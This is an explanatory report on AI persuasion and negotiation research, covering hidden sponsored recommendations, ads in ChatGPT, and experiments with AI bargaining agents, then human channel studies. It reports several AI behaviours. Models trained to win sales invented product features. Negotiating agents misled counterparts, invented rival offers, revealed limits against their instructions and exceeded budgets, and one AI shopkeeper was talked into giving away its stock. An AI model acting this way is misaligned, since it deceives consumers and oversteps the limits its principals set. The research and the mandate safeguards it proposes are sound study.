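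The low scores therefore come mainly from shoppers who suspected nothing. Those who did suspect the chatbot could usually tell which book it was pushing. When the persuasion was hidden, only 14.6% reported a bias, compared with 11.7% on the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. A company or regulator relying on complaints would have had trouble telling the two apart.

The score of 35.1% for labelled persuasion is harder to interpret. Participants had read a warning and seen the labels, yet only 39.9% said they had noticed a bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. But the researchers asked about "bias", and someone who saw a labelled book as ordinary, open advertising could reasonably have answered no. The score therefore probably understates how many people knew which books had a sponsor. Some people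 presumably knew a book was sponsored and chose it anyway, which makes the choices more striking.

### Were the shoppers harmed?

To test whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 instead. They had tried $2 in a pilot, and almost everyone took the money. At $1, between 61% and 70% of participants in every condition still gave up the book. Participants believed at the time that they would receive their choice, although the researchers later had to pay out the book's price in cash.

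The share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in should have readily taken the dollar. Participants in all conditions were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

This is some evidence against serious regret, but steering may still have left shoppers worse off. Suppose a shopper would get $5 worth of enjoyment from the book she would have chosen alone, but gets $3 worth from the one the chatbot pushed. She would turn down the dollar in either case, so the test misses her $2 loss. The test is also imprecise. Compared with the search page, persuasion could have done anything from lowering the share who kept their book by 4.7 points to raising it by 13.8.

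The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (about one in six) switched to the dollar, while five people switched the other way. Some may have switched because they were annoyed at the hidden sponsorship, not because they had changed their minds about the book, since the share keeping their book also fell by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only placed the sponsored book first.

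The experiment's design kept the harm small. All five books were well regarded and roughly matched the request, the sponsored one was picked at random, and participants didn't spend their own money. In a real shop, sponsorship goes to whoever pays for it, and sellers can afford to pay most for products with high profit margins. If an assistant could move a third of its users to a product that costs $20 more than an equally good one, the average loss would be about $7 per user. The experiment doesn't show that an assistant could do this, because people look harder at the price when they are spending their own money.

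Most participants apparently cared little about which book they got, and people with weak preferences are easy to steer. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up online. Both facts suggest the effect would be smaller for a laptop or a mortgage. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match products to the shopper instead of choosing them at random, and shoppers may come to trust an assistant over many purchases. It is unclear which of these differences matter more, and the experiment covered only one session and one kind of product.

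Businesses can lose as well as shoppers. The publishers of the four other books lost sales because the chatbot undersold them, and would have lost them even if every buyer was content. Akbulut and colleagues regard subverting a person's reasoning as a harm in itself, so on their view hidden persuasion can be harmful even when nobody loses money.

### What happens when a model is trained to win sales

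The models in the book experiment promoted certain titles because their instructions told them to. A company could instead train a model on whatever text sells best and leave it to find its own methods. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this makes a model less honest even when its instructions tell it to stay true to the product description. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, as follows:

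1. The model read a real Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two sales pitches, reasoning in writing before each one.
2. Twenty simulated customers commented on both pitches, and each chose one to buy from. The customers were another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers trained the model to make the majority's favourite pitch, and the reasoning behind it, more likely. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
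4. The trained model wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and simulated customers compared them with pitches from the untrained version.

GPT-4o then judged whether each pitch was an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. It agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 sampled pitches. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about the material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description didn't mention.

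The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that Llama's trained version won 56.3% of comparisons, where an even match would give 50%. The rise in deceptive marketing is relative, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different training methods. With text feedback, which produced the 14.0% rise, the sales gain was 5.9 points.

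El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers who had only demographic profiles, such as a rural woman of 35 with a high income. With text feedback, the results were:

| Model and simulated customers | Win rate against the untrained version | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, characters | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
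| Qwen, characters | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The evidence for the headline case is weak. The researchers measured misrepresentation three times for each version of the model. Two of the three measurements gave the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training, so the average rose mostly because one measurement before training was low. Llama's rise with demographic customers is much clearer, because all three measurements after training were higher than any before it.

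Qwen became much better at selling to the demographic customers, and its pitches stayed about as honest as before. With the other customers, its pitches became less honest and it hardly sold any better. So training a model to sell can make it more deceptive without anyone intending it, but can also increase sales without increasing deception. A deployer couldn't tell from sales figures which had happened, and would have to measure honesty separately.

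Since GPT-4o-mini simulated the customers, the sales gain might have reflected only the kind of text that model tends to choose. El and Zou checked this by showing 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's text in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the simulated result. They said which text would make them more likely to buy, but spent no money. El and Zou also did no training on human customers, who might notice an invented feature and return the product. Such returns could train the model not to lie.

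A rise of three misleading pitches per thousand would add about 3,000 across a million pitches. The training takes only one to two hours on a single graphics processor. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election version as unsafe but let them train the sales version.

### Advertising inside AI assistants

How much of this applies to the assistants people already use depends on whether their developers let advertisers influence the answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. By October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT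 ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are labeled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and do not influence them. OpenAI selects ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Ads don't appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, or to users who are or seem to be under 18. Only users of the free and cheapest paid plans see ads, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages per day.

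When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic was promoting its assistant Claude as free of ads inside conversations, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted at the time that Google was also experimenting with chatbot ads. Reports cited by Salvi and colleagues say Google put ads in its AI search summaries in 2024.

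If OpenAI keeps to its rules, its ads are closest to the placement condition in the book experiment, where the chatbot had little effect on what people chose. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows those rules. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, but these measures wouldn't reveal biased answers. Participants in the book experiment rated the persuasive chatbot as highly as the neutral one, and both above the search page.

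OpenAI is also testing an ad format that allows more active persuasion. In September it began trials of business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers, according to Geo News. *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (Shopifreaks, 2026) had described the format a month earlier. Clicking the ad opens a chat with the advertiser's own agent, which the advertiser supplies with instructions, product data and forms for collecting customers' details. ChatGPT's answers can remain independent because the selling happens in a separate conversation. The nearest comparison is the labelled persuasion condition, in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, though someone who clicks on a company's ad has a clearer idea of whom the agent works for.

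## What happens when AI agents negotiate?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, explain the basic model of price negotiation with a kilogram of rice. The seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, and the buyer could buy the same amount elsewhere for $2. These are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than they would be elsewhere, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. At a price p, the seller gains p − 1 and the buyer gains 2 − p. The gains add up to $1, the surplus, so the price only determines how they split it. If they don't agree on a price, neither gets any of the surplus.

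The Nash bargaining solution is one standard answer to how the buyer and seller should divide the gains from trade. It is the price p that maximizes the product of their two gains, (p − 1)(2 − p). That product is 0.25 at $1.50 but only 0.16 at $1.80. When money is worth the same to both sides, as here, the solution is halfway between their reservation prices.

Usually neither side knows the other's reservation price, so each makes an opening offer, or anchor, and then concedes gradually. Suppose the seller opens at $1.95 and the buyer at $1.20. If both concede at the same pace, they meet at about $1.58, and the seller gains about 8 cents over an even split by opening more boldly. If the buyer concedes twice as fast as the seller, they meet at $1.70.

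Patience matters because waiting costs something. Suppose the two take turns making offers for up to three rounds, starting with the seller. Each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to 60% for the seller and to 40% for the less patient buyer. The outcome follows from reasoning backwards:

1. In round three, a buyer who refuses gets nothing, so the seller can demand practically the whole dollar.
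2. In round two, the buyer makes the offer. A dollar one round later is worth 60 cents to the seller now, so the buyer must give up 60 cents and keeps 40.
3. In round one, those 40 cents are worth only 16 to the buyer. The seller therefore offers 16 cents of the surplus, which means a price of $1.84, and the buyer accepts.

If the buyer were the patient one and the seller the impatient one, the same reasoning would give $1.64.

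In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people, mostly students at the University of Osaka, played this game for money, splitting 100 points instead of a dollar. Hardly anyone offered 16 points. People offered each other about 42 on average, and the AI model GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 in 253 of 260 cases. The theory is useful for showing which way patience pushes the price, but both people and AI models stay much closer to an even split than it predicts.

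### Better and worse agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company let its model Claude trade for 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

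Every agent in that real market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic also ran three other versions at the same time, in which no goods were exchanged. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest current model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

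People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal favoured neither side. Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets, but few people know what an item like a used folding bike should cost.

The evidence that people represented by Haiku got worse deals is stronger than the evidence that they didn't notice. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A sample this small would often miss a moderate preference for the better agent. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot, and its participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues and spent money their employer had given them. Items weren't matched with buyers at random, so part of the price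 gap may come from Opus finding better matches.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found a similar gap between older models in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with negotiations between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, sellers with weaker models took in 7% to 14% less, while buyers with weaker models paid only 1% to 2% more. This suggests that a weaker agent costs a small business more than it costs a shopper, at least when both sides know the list price and the seller has to defend it.

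Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The more capable model usually took the larger share when both came from the same developer, but this pattern did not hold across developers. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, is highly capable but kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the other two developers' best models. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 70% of the surplus on average for Alibaba's models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. A firm that picks a model by its general test scores may therefore get an agent that tends to concede.

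Evidence on whether tough instructions help is mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers initially asked for. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger contest between agents with instructions written by people, in which dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. Warm agents did better on other outcomes, such as reaching agreement at all. Project Deal may have been too small and too friendly to show an effect from aggressive bargaining.

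### When agents mislead, and when they believe

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a simulated market to test whether agents lie about their reservation prices, the limits on what they will pay or accept. A buyer and a seller bargained over ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and when the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range in which its counterpart's lay.

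Another model, GPT-5.2, read every conversation and rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 2 means the agent withheld its limit without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they mostly misled without telling an outright lie. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The less informed agents were somewhat trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents were more sceptical.

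Game theory predicts that the informed side should take most of the surplus. The opposite happened with every model:

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring: the uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers, and the informed agents made concessions towards those offers. Perhaps an agent concedes more easily when it can see how much room there is, and keeps pushing when it can't. Misleading the counterpart did not benefit the agent that did it.

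Deception can be profitable in other settings. *Talking terms*, a study of simulated supply chains, reports that deceiving AI agents about costs could improve the supplier's result at the expense of the retailers and the chain as a whole. The prediction from game theory may also come true as models improve, because the informed agents in the rice market failed to use their advantage.

Training can teach AI agents to take more of the surplus in a negotiation. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. Training the buyer moved the price in the buyer's favour by 45% of the surplus, and training the seller moved it in the seller's favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. Honesty fell in both roles, by up to 0.72 points for sellers. With the method that produced the 47% shift, the average price was above the most that the untrained buyer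 should have paid, so the buyer's principal would have been better off without a deal.

El and Zou likewise found that training a model to win sales can make it less honest. In the rice market, though, the trained agents' messages hardly changed from bland pleasantries, even as their offers moved past the counterpart's limit. As with the book recommendations, checking each sentence separately would miss much of the harm. When the same model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus.

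### Patience as a setting

Liang and Xu studied a harder problem than negotiating a single price. A buyer and a supplier negotiate both the quantity and the total payment, but only the buyer knows how well the product will sell. Each agent's instructions included a number for its patience. At 0.9, a deal made one round later is worth 90% as much to the agent, and at 0.4 it is worth 40%. Each agent also knew the other's number.

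The agents' assigned patience levels explained 90% of the variation in how they divided the surplus that the experiment's design could account for. The kind of buyer, who made the first offer and how capable the models were explained the other 10%. The 90% figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers set patience to very different levels and told each agent how patient the other was, which a real counterpart would have to guess. Still, the agents clearly acted on the patience number in their instructions.

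When people bargain for themselves, their patience depends on their situation, such as how soon they need the money. But they can tell an agent to act more or less patient than they are. Liang and Xu calculated whether this would earn them more. For firms that lost a moderate amount from delay (patience of 0.7), seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when told to act as if their patience were 0.9. For firms that lost little from delay (0.9), no model gained on average as a seller from being told to act more or less patient, but five of the nine did better as buyers when told to act less patient. This is surprising because impatience should weaken a buyer. The agents took three rounds on average, where the theory predicts little more than one, so less patient buyers may have done better by wasting less time.

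An agent in such a conversation can say something false without lying. If a landlord who urgently needs a tenant tells the agent that there is no hurry, the agent can repeat this in good faith.

### People and machines at the same table

Early comparisons had people and AI models bargain separately. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. GPT-4o played the same games against copies of itself. With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of the possible gains from trade and GPT-4o achieved 62%. GPT-4o made cautious offers that its counterparts usually accepted, while people proposed fairer-looking trades that others rejected more often.

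In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI models bargained over the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People settled at the midpoint, $230,000, while four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with itself, settled between $225,000 and $228,500. Some of the AI sellers had revealed their minimum price early on, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small models, and later work with a wider range of models contradicts their conclusion.

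Consumers can already send an agent to bargain with a firm. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose Muse agent, made by Meta, phoned to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. It is therefore starting to matter in practice whether people give an AI a better or worse deal than they would give a person.

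In Fu and colleagues' experiment, some participants bargained with another person and others with GPT-5.4. They offered people 41.7 points on average and the AI 38.2. They accepted offers below half about equally often from a person (85%) and from the AI (86%). A third group also bargained with the AI, but the AI's earnings could go to another participant. This group accepted 98% of offers below half.

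Fu and colleagues interpret this as concern for the other person, but some participants may have accepted because they expected to profit from the AI's share themselves. Participants in this group heard only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. The experiment was also small, with 26 people in each group.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of being labelled as AI in an experiment with 2,234 people. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Everyone was human, but the software presented some players to the others as AI. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less per round. They were slightly more likely to be left out of the deal, but most of the gap came from getting fewer points when they were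 included.

The gap was 14.8 pence per round in groups that read that the AI was acting for a human and 16.0 pence in groups where it seemed to act for itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who sends an agent that is openly an AI may therefore get a worse deal, even when the agent bargains as well as a person would.

Other results are mixed. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike in a game with one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In a similar game that TechRound describes, 49% of people accepted 10 cents from a supposed AI, compared with 38% from a person. Presumably people take less offence at stingy offers from an AI, which would help an AI that makes them. In a study by Chen and Huang (2026), summarised by Fu and colleagues, human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The results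 mostly resembled those between humans, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, also call the evidence mixed.

Most of these experiments measured how people react to an AI, and the AI was often a standard model with simple instructions. They provide little evidence of how people would fare against an agent that a firm had trained on thousands of its own negotiations.

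### What should an agent's mandate contain?

A mandate is the authority a principal gives an agent and the limits on that authority. The bargaining model suggests four rules for mandates. Two, price bounds and secrecy about the reservation price, mainly protect the principal. A ban on invented offers protects the counterpart, and a sign-off rule can help both sides.

**Price bounds.** The simplest rule forbids the agent to agree to a price beyond the principal's limit, but agents do break such limits. In the simulated sales of Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, and even o3, the best negotiator overall, did so in 2.7%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one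 side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. People can also talk an agent out of its instructions. *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Ordinary software that checks each deal before it becomes binding would stop all of these failures, whether they came from bad arithmetic, a trick or a lie. It costs little, and Liang and Xu consider it essential for weaker models.

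Price bounds prevent ruinous deals but still allow poor ones, such as a buyer with a $2 limit paying $1.95 for the rice. A generous limit can even lead to worse deals. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some paid more than the list price. Discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the most and least generous budgets, though this is probably partly because a buyer with little money can only close at a low price. One possible solution is to give the agent an ambitious target and keep the real limit in the checking software, where the agent can't see it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

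**An agent should not reveal its user's reservation price.** A seller who learns that the buyer would pay $2 has little reason to accept $1.50. In many of the overpriced deals that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent answered, although it had been instructed not to reveal this unless necessary, and the seller then steered the price towards that figure. Agents with access to a person's emails or bank account could reveal much more about that person.

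Two parties who know each other's limits can see at once whether a deal is possible. A counterpart who knows your limit doesn't necessarily exploit it either. In the rice market, agents with full information divided the surplus almost evenly. Silence is still the safer default, because a principal can reveal a limit later but can't take it back once it is known. The agent doesn't have to lie to keep the limit secret, because it can decline to answer. But instructions to keep quiet often fail, so hiding the number from the agent would again be more reliable.

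**Agents should not invent rival offers.** A claim like "Another buyer has offered $1.90" is powerful because it changes what prices the buyer thinks both sides would accept. If the claim is false, the buyer may overpay or walk away from a deal that would have helped both. In the house negotiations, GPT-o4-mini invented such an alternative 7% of the time. A ban would be fairly easy to check, because the deployer can show whether the other offer existed.

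However, human bargainers in the same setting did it 3% of the time, so a rule that covers only AI agents would leave their principals facing people who can still bluff. That disadvantage may be small, given how little the informed agents in the rice market gained from misleading claims. Deciding where the ban should stop is a more serious problem. Whether a rival offer exists is a matter of fact, but a claim like "$1.95 is a fair price" is harder to call false, and people disagree about whether such bluffing counts as manipulation. The rule would also have to cover what the principal tells the agent, because otherwise a seller could invent a buyer in the instructions and the agent could repeat the claim without lying.

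**Sign-off above a threshold.** In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The price was within bounds and nobody had lied, but the owner would have stopped the purchase if he had checked it. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should trade without any human check in the real world. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since consulted law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side. Shoppers also seem to want to make the final decision, since surveys that NEPM cites show their trust in agents falling sharply at the checkout.

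Firms often already limit what AI negotiators can decide on their own. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) describes an intermediate stage in which the system can adjust prices within set limits while people keep control of critical decisions. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) notes that purchasing departments currently use AI negotiators for non-critical spending. Needing approval can also strengthen an agent's bargaining position, because "my client won't accept that" is more believable when the client must approve the deal.

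Approval takes time, though, and a buyer with thousands of small suppliers uses an agent because nobody has time to read each contract. The approval threshold therefore has to be high enough to let routine deals through, and it shouldn't depend on price alone, since a cheap subscription that renews every year can cost more than an expensive chair. People also judge finished deals poorly. If Project Deal's participants couldn't tell an Opus price from a Haiku price, they would probably have approved both. Someone approving each deal would catch the second snowboard, but would catch the $38 bike only if the approval screen showed what similar bikes had sold for.

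## How do channels change persuasion and bargaining between people?

Researchers have compared text, voice and face-to-face contact between people since the 1970s. Their results give some idea of what a voice or a face might add to an AI agent, and when it might hinder the agent.

### Three theories of what a channel does

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea of social presence in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976). According to their theory, the other person seems more real when a channel carries more cues, such as tone of voice, gaze and facial expression. A speaker's personal qualities should therefore matter most in person, somewhat less on video, less again by phone, and least in text.

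Richard Daft and Robert Lengel (1986), who studied how organisations handle information, called a channel rich if it allows quick feedback and carries many cues. They argued that people need rich channels for ambiguous matters but not for routine ones. For example, two firms can settle a price by email but should meet if they disagree about what their contract means.

In Joseph Walther's hyperpersonal model (1996), text can bring people closer than meeting in person would, even though it carries fewer cues. A writer can choose what to reveal and take time to phrase it, and the reader fills in the gaps, often flatteringly. Each then responds to an idealised version of the other.

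| Theory | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | The other person seems least real, so content matters most | The other person seems more real | Closest to meeting |
| Media richness | Enough for clear, routine matters | Better for ambiguous matters | Best of the three for ambiguous matters |
| Hyperpersonal model | Can create more closeness than meeting | Less time to edit, less left to imagine | Least room for an idealised image |

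An experiment by Tidwell and Walther (2002) gives the hyperpersonal model some support. Strangers who got acquainted by text devoted a larger share of their conversation to questions and personal disclosures than strangers who met in person, according to Nadler and Shestowsky's review of research on electronic bargaining, *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other*. But people who meet in person also exchange greetings, "uh-huhs" and other small talk, which lowers the share of everything else, so the strangers who met may have disclosed just as much in total.

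Ranking channels by the number of cues also has a problem. Michael Kraus argues in *Voice-Only Communication and Empathic Accuracy* (2017) that people judge emotions more accurately from a voice alone than from a voice and a face together, because the words and the way someone says them already convey a lot. If that's right, a person dealing with an AI agent by phone loses less by not seeing a face than social presence theory suggests.

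### Persuasion: the speaker against the argument

Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly, in *Communication Modality as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1983), gave students the same message from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker, in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on tape than in writing, while the unlikeable one was more persuasive in writing. A voice or face draws attention to the speaker, which helps only if the audience likes the speaker. In Chaiken and Eagly's earlier experiment (1976), a message that was easy to understand persuaded best on video and a hard one in writing, presumably because readers can slow down and reread.

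Morley and Stephenson (1977) found something similar in bargaining when they gave one negotiator in each pair many good arguments and the other a weak case. Negotiators with the strong case did better by phone than face to face, and those with the weak case did better face to face.

Researchers disagree about why. Nadler and Shestowsky think that people who can see each other pay less attention to the quality of the arguments. But Drolet and Morris (2000), in *Rapport in Conflict Resolution*, attribute the same result to the stronger side going easier on an opponent it can see. The outcomes alone don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for AI agents. An agent with a weak case could benefit from having a face if faces distract the listener. But if a face mainly makes the stronger party kinder, the effect depends on that party being capable of kindness.

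The largest modern test of video against text found a small advantage for video. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. The first used political advertisements, and the second used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or see nothing.

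The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 3 points.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video over text | 0.26 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Agreement with the message, video over text | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD |
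| Agreement with the message, text over nothing | 0.07 SD | 0.14 SD |

People who saw a politician say something on video were noticeably more certain that the politician had said it, but only slightly more likely to agree. This held for all kinds of clips, and the largest increase in agreement for any clip was smaller than the smallest increase in certainty.

Video's advantage over text was "minimal" in absolute size, but the transcripts also had little effect, and for the political advertisements video had about twice the effect of text. Transcripts are clumsy to read, though, and a proper article might have done better. The experiments also gave each participant a message to watch or read, whereas people elsewhere can scroll past it. Wittenberg later investigated whether video's real advantage is that it captures and holds attention, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*.

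The channel matters far more when a stranger asks for a favour. In *Ask in Person*, Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns (2017) had 45 people ask 450 strangers to fill in a survey, using the same wording either face to face or by email. Asking in person was about 34 times as effective, but the askers had expected the two methods to work about equally well.

A ratio of 34 and a difference of 0.1 SD can both be right because they come from different tasks. Most people find it more awkward to refuse someone standing in front of them than to disagree privately with a video. They can also delete an email without replying, and an emailed link from a stranger looks suspicious. The ratio therefore reflects social pressure, trust and attention, and is weak evidence of how well either channel changes minds. Even in email, a small sign that the sender is a real person can help. Nadler and Shestowsky cite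 an experiment in which more people answered an emailed survey request when it included the sender's photograph.

The effect of a channel can also depend on who is being persuaded. In an experiment by Guadagno and Cialdini (2002), also described in the review, people discussed university exams with a researcher's accomplice of their own sex. Women were more persuaded face to face than by email, while the channel made no difference for men. Averages across all participants may hide such differences, though an experiment on a single topic is weak evidence about men and women in general.

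### Bargaining: when does it help to see the other side?

In bargaining experiments, text has tended to produce the least trust. In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (Bos, Olson and colleagues, 2002), groups played a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Groups that communicated by audio or video developed nearly as much trust as those that met in person, and all three did significantly better than groups using text chat. Adding video to voice therefore made little difference. Olson and Olson (2000) summarised earlier laboratory work that ranked the channels in the same general order, with meeting in person first, then telephone, chat and email. People using email behaved mostly selfishly.

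Less trust can lead to more exploitation. In Valley, Moag and Bazerman (1998), pairs bargained face to face, by phone or in writing over the sale of a company whose value only the seller knew. According to Nadler and Shestowsky, sellers rarely exploited this advantage face to face but exploited it considerably in writing.

Communication can also help buyers and sellers reach deals that game theory predicts they will miss. *How communication improves efficiency in bargaining games*, by Valley, Thompson and colleagues, studied a game in which a buyer and a seller each had a private reservation price and submitted a sealed bid. People who talked beforehand captured more of the possible gains than theory predicted, especially when they talked face to face. Many agreed on a single price that both would then bid. They seldom did so by being open with each other, since both sides revealed their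 true reservation prices in only 4% of cases.

Drolet and Morris tested what seeing the other person's face contributes to a negotiation. They divided 134 business students into union and management negotiators in a simulated strike over wages. Every day of the strike cost both sides money. The negotiators couldn't speak, and exchanged written wage offers once a day until the offers overlapped. Some pairs sat facing each other, and others sat side by side without looking at each other.

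Pairs who could see each other settled after 8.2 days on average, compared with 12.9 days for pairs who couldn't. Seeing each other helped both sides compromise sooner, which saved them both money. It didn't make management give more away, since the agreed wages were almost the same, at $10.53 and $10.56 an hour.

In a second experiment, 21 pairs of students chatted for about seven minutes, either in person or over a speakerphone, and then went to separate rooms. There, they unexpectedly had to play a game as rival firms deciding whether to advertise. Each would get $6 if neither advertised and $3 if both did. If only one advertised, it would get $9 and the other $1. Neither player advertised in 64% of the pairs who had talked in person and 20% of those who had talked by phone.

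That is seven pairs out of eleven against two out of ten, so the gap would have been much smaller if a couple of pairs had decided differently. To test whether rapport explained the gap, Drolet and Morris combined the students' own ratings of rapport with those of two judges, who watched silent recordings and rated how well the students' movements and expressions matched. Once they accounted for rapport, the channel made no further difference. Neither a good mood nor an expectation that the other person would cooperate explained the result.

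Across many experiments, people who negotiated face to face were on average less hostile and earned higher profits than those who negotiated by phone, text or video. But the results varied a lot, and text negotiation is fairly easy to improve.

### A short chat before the emails

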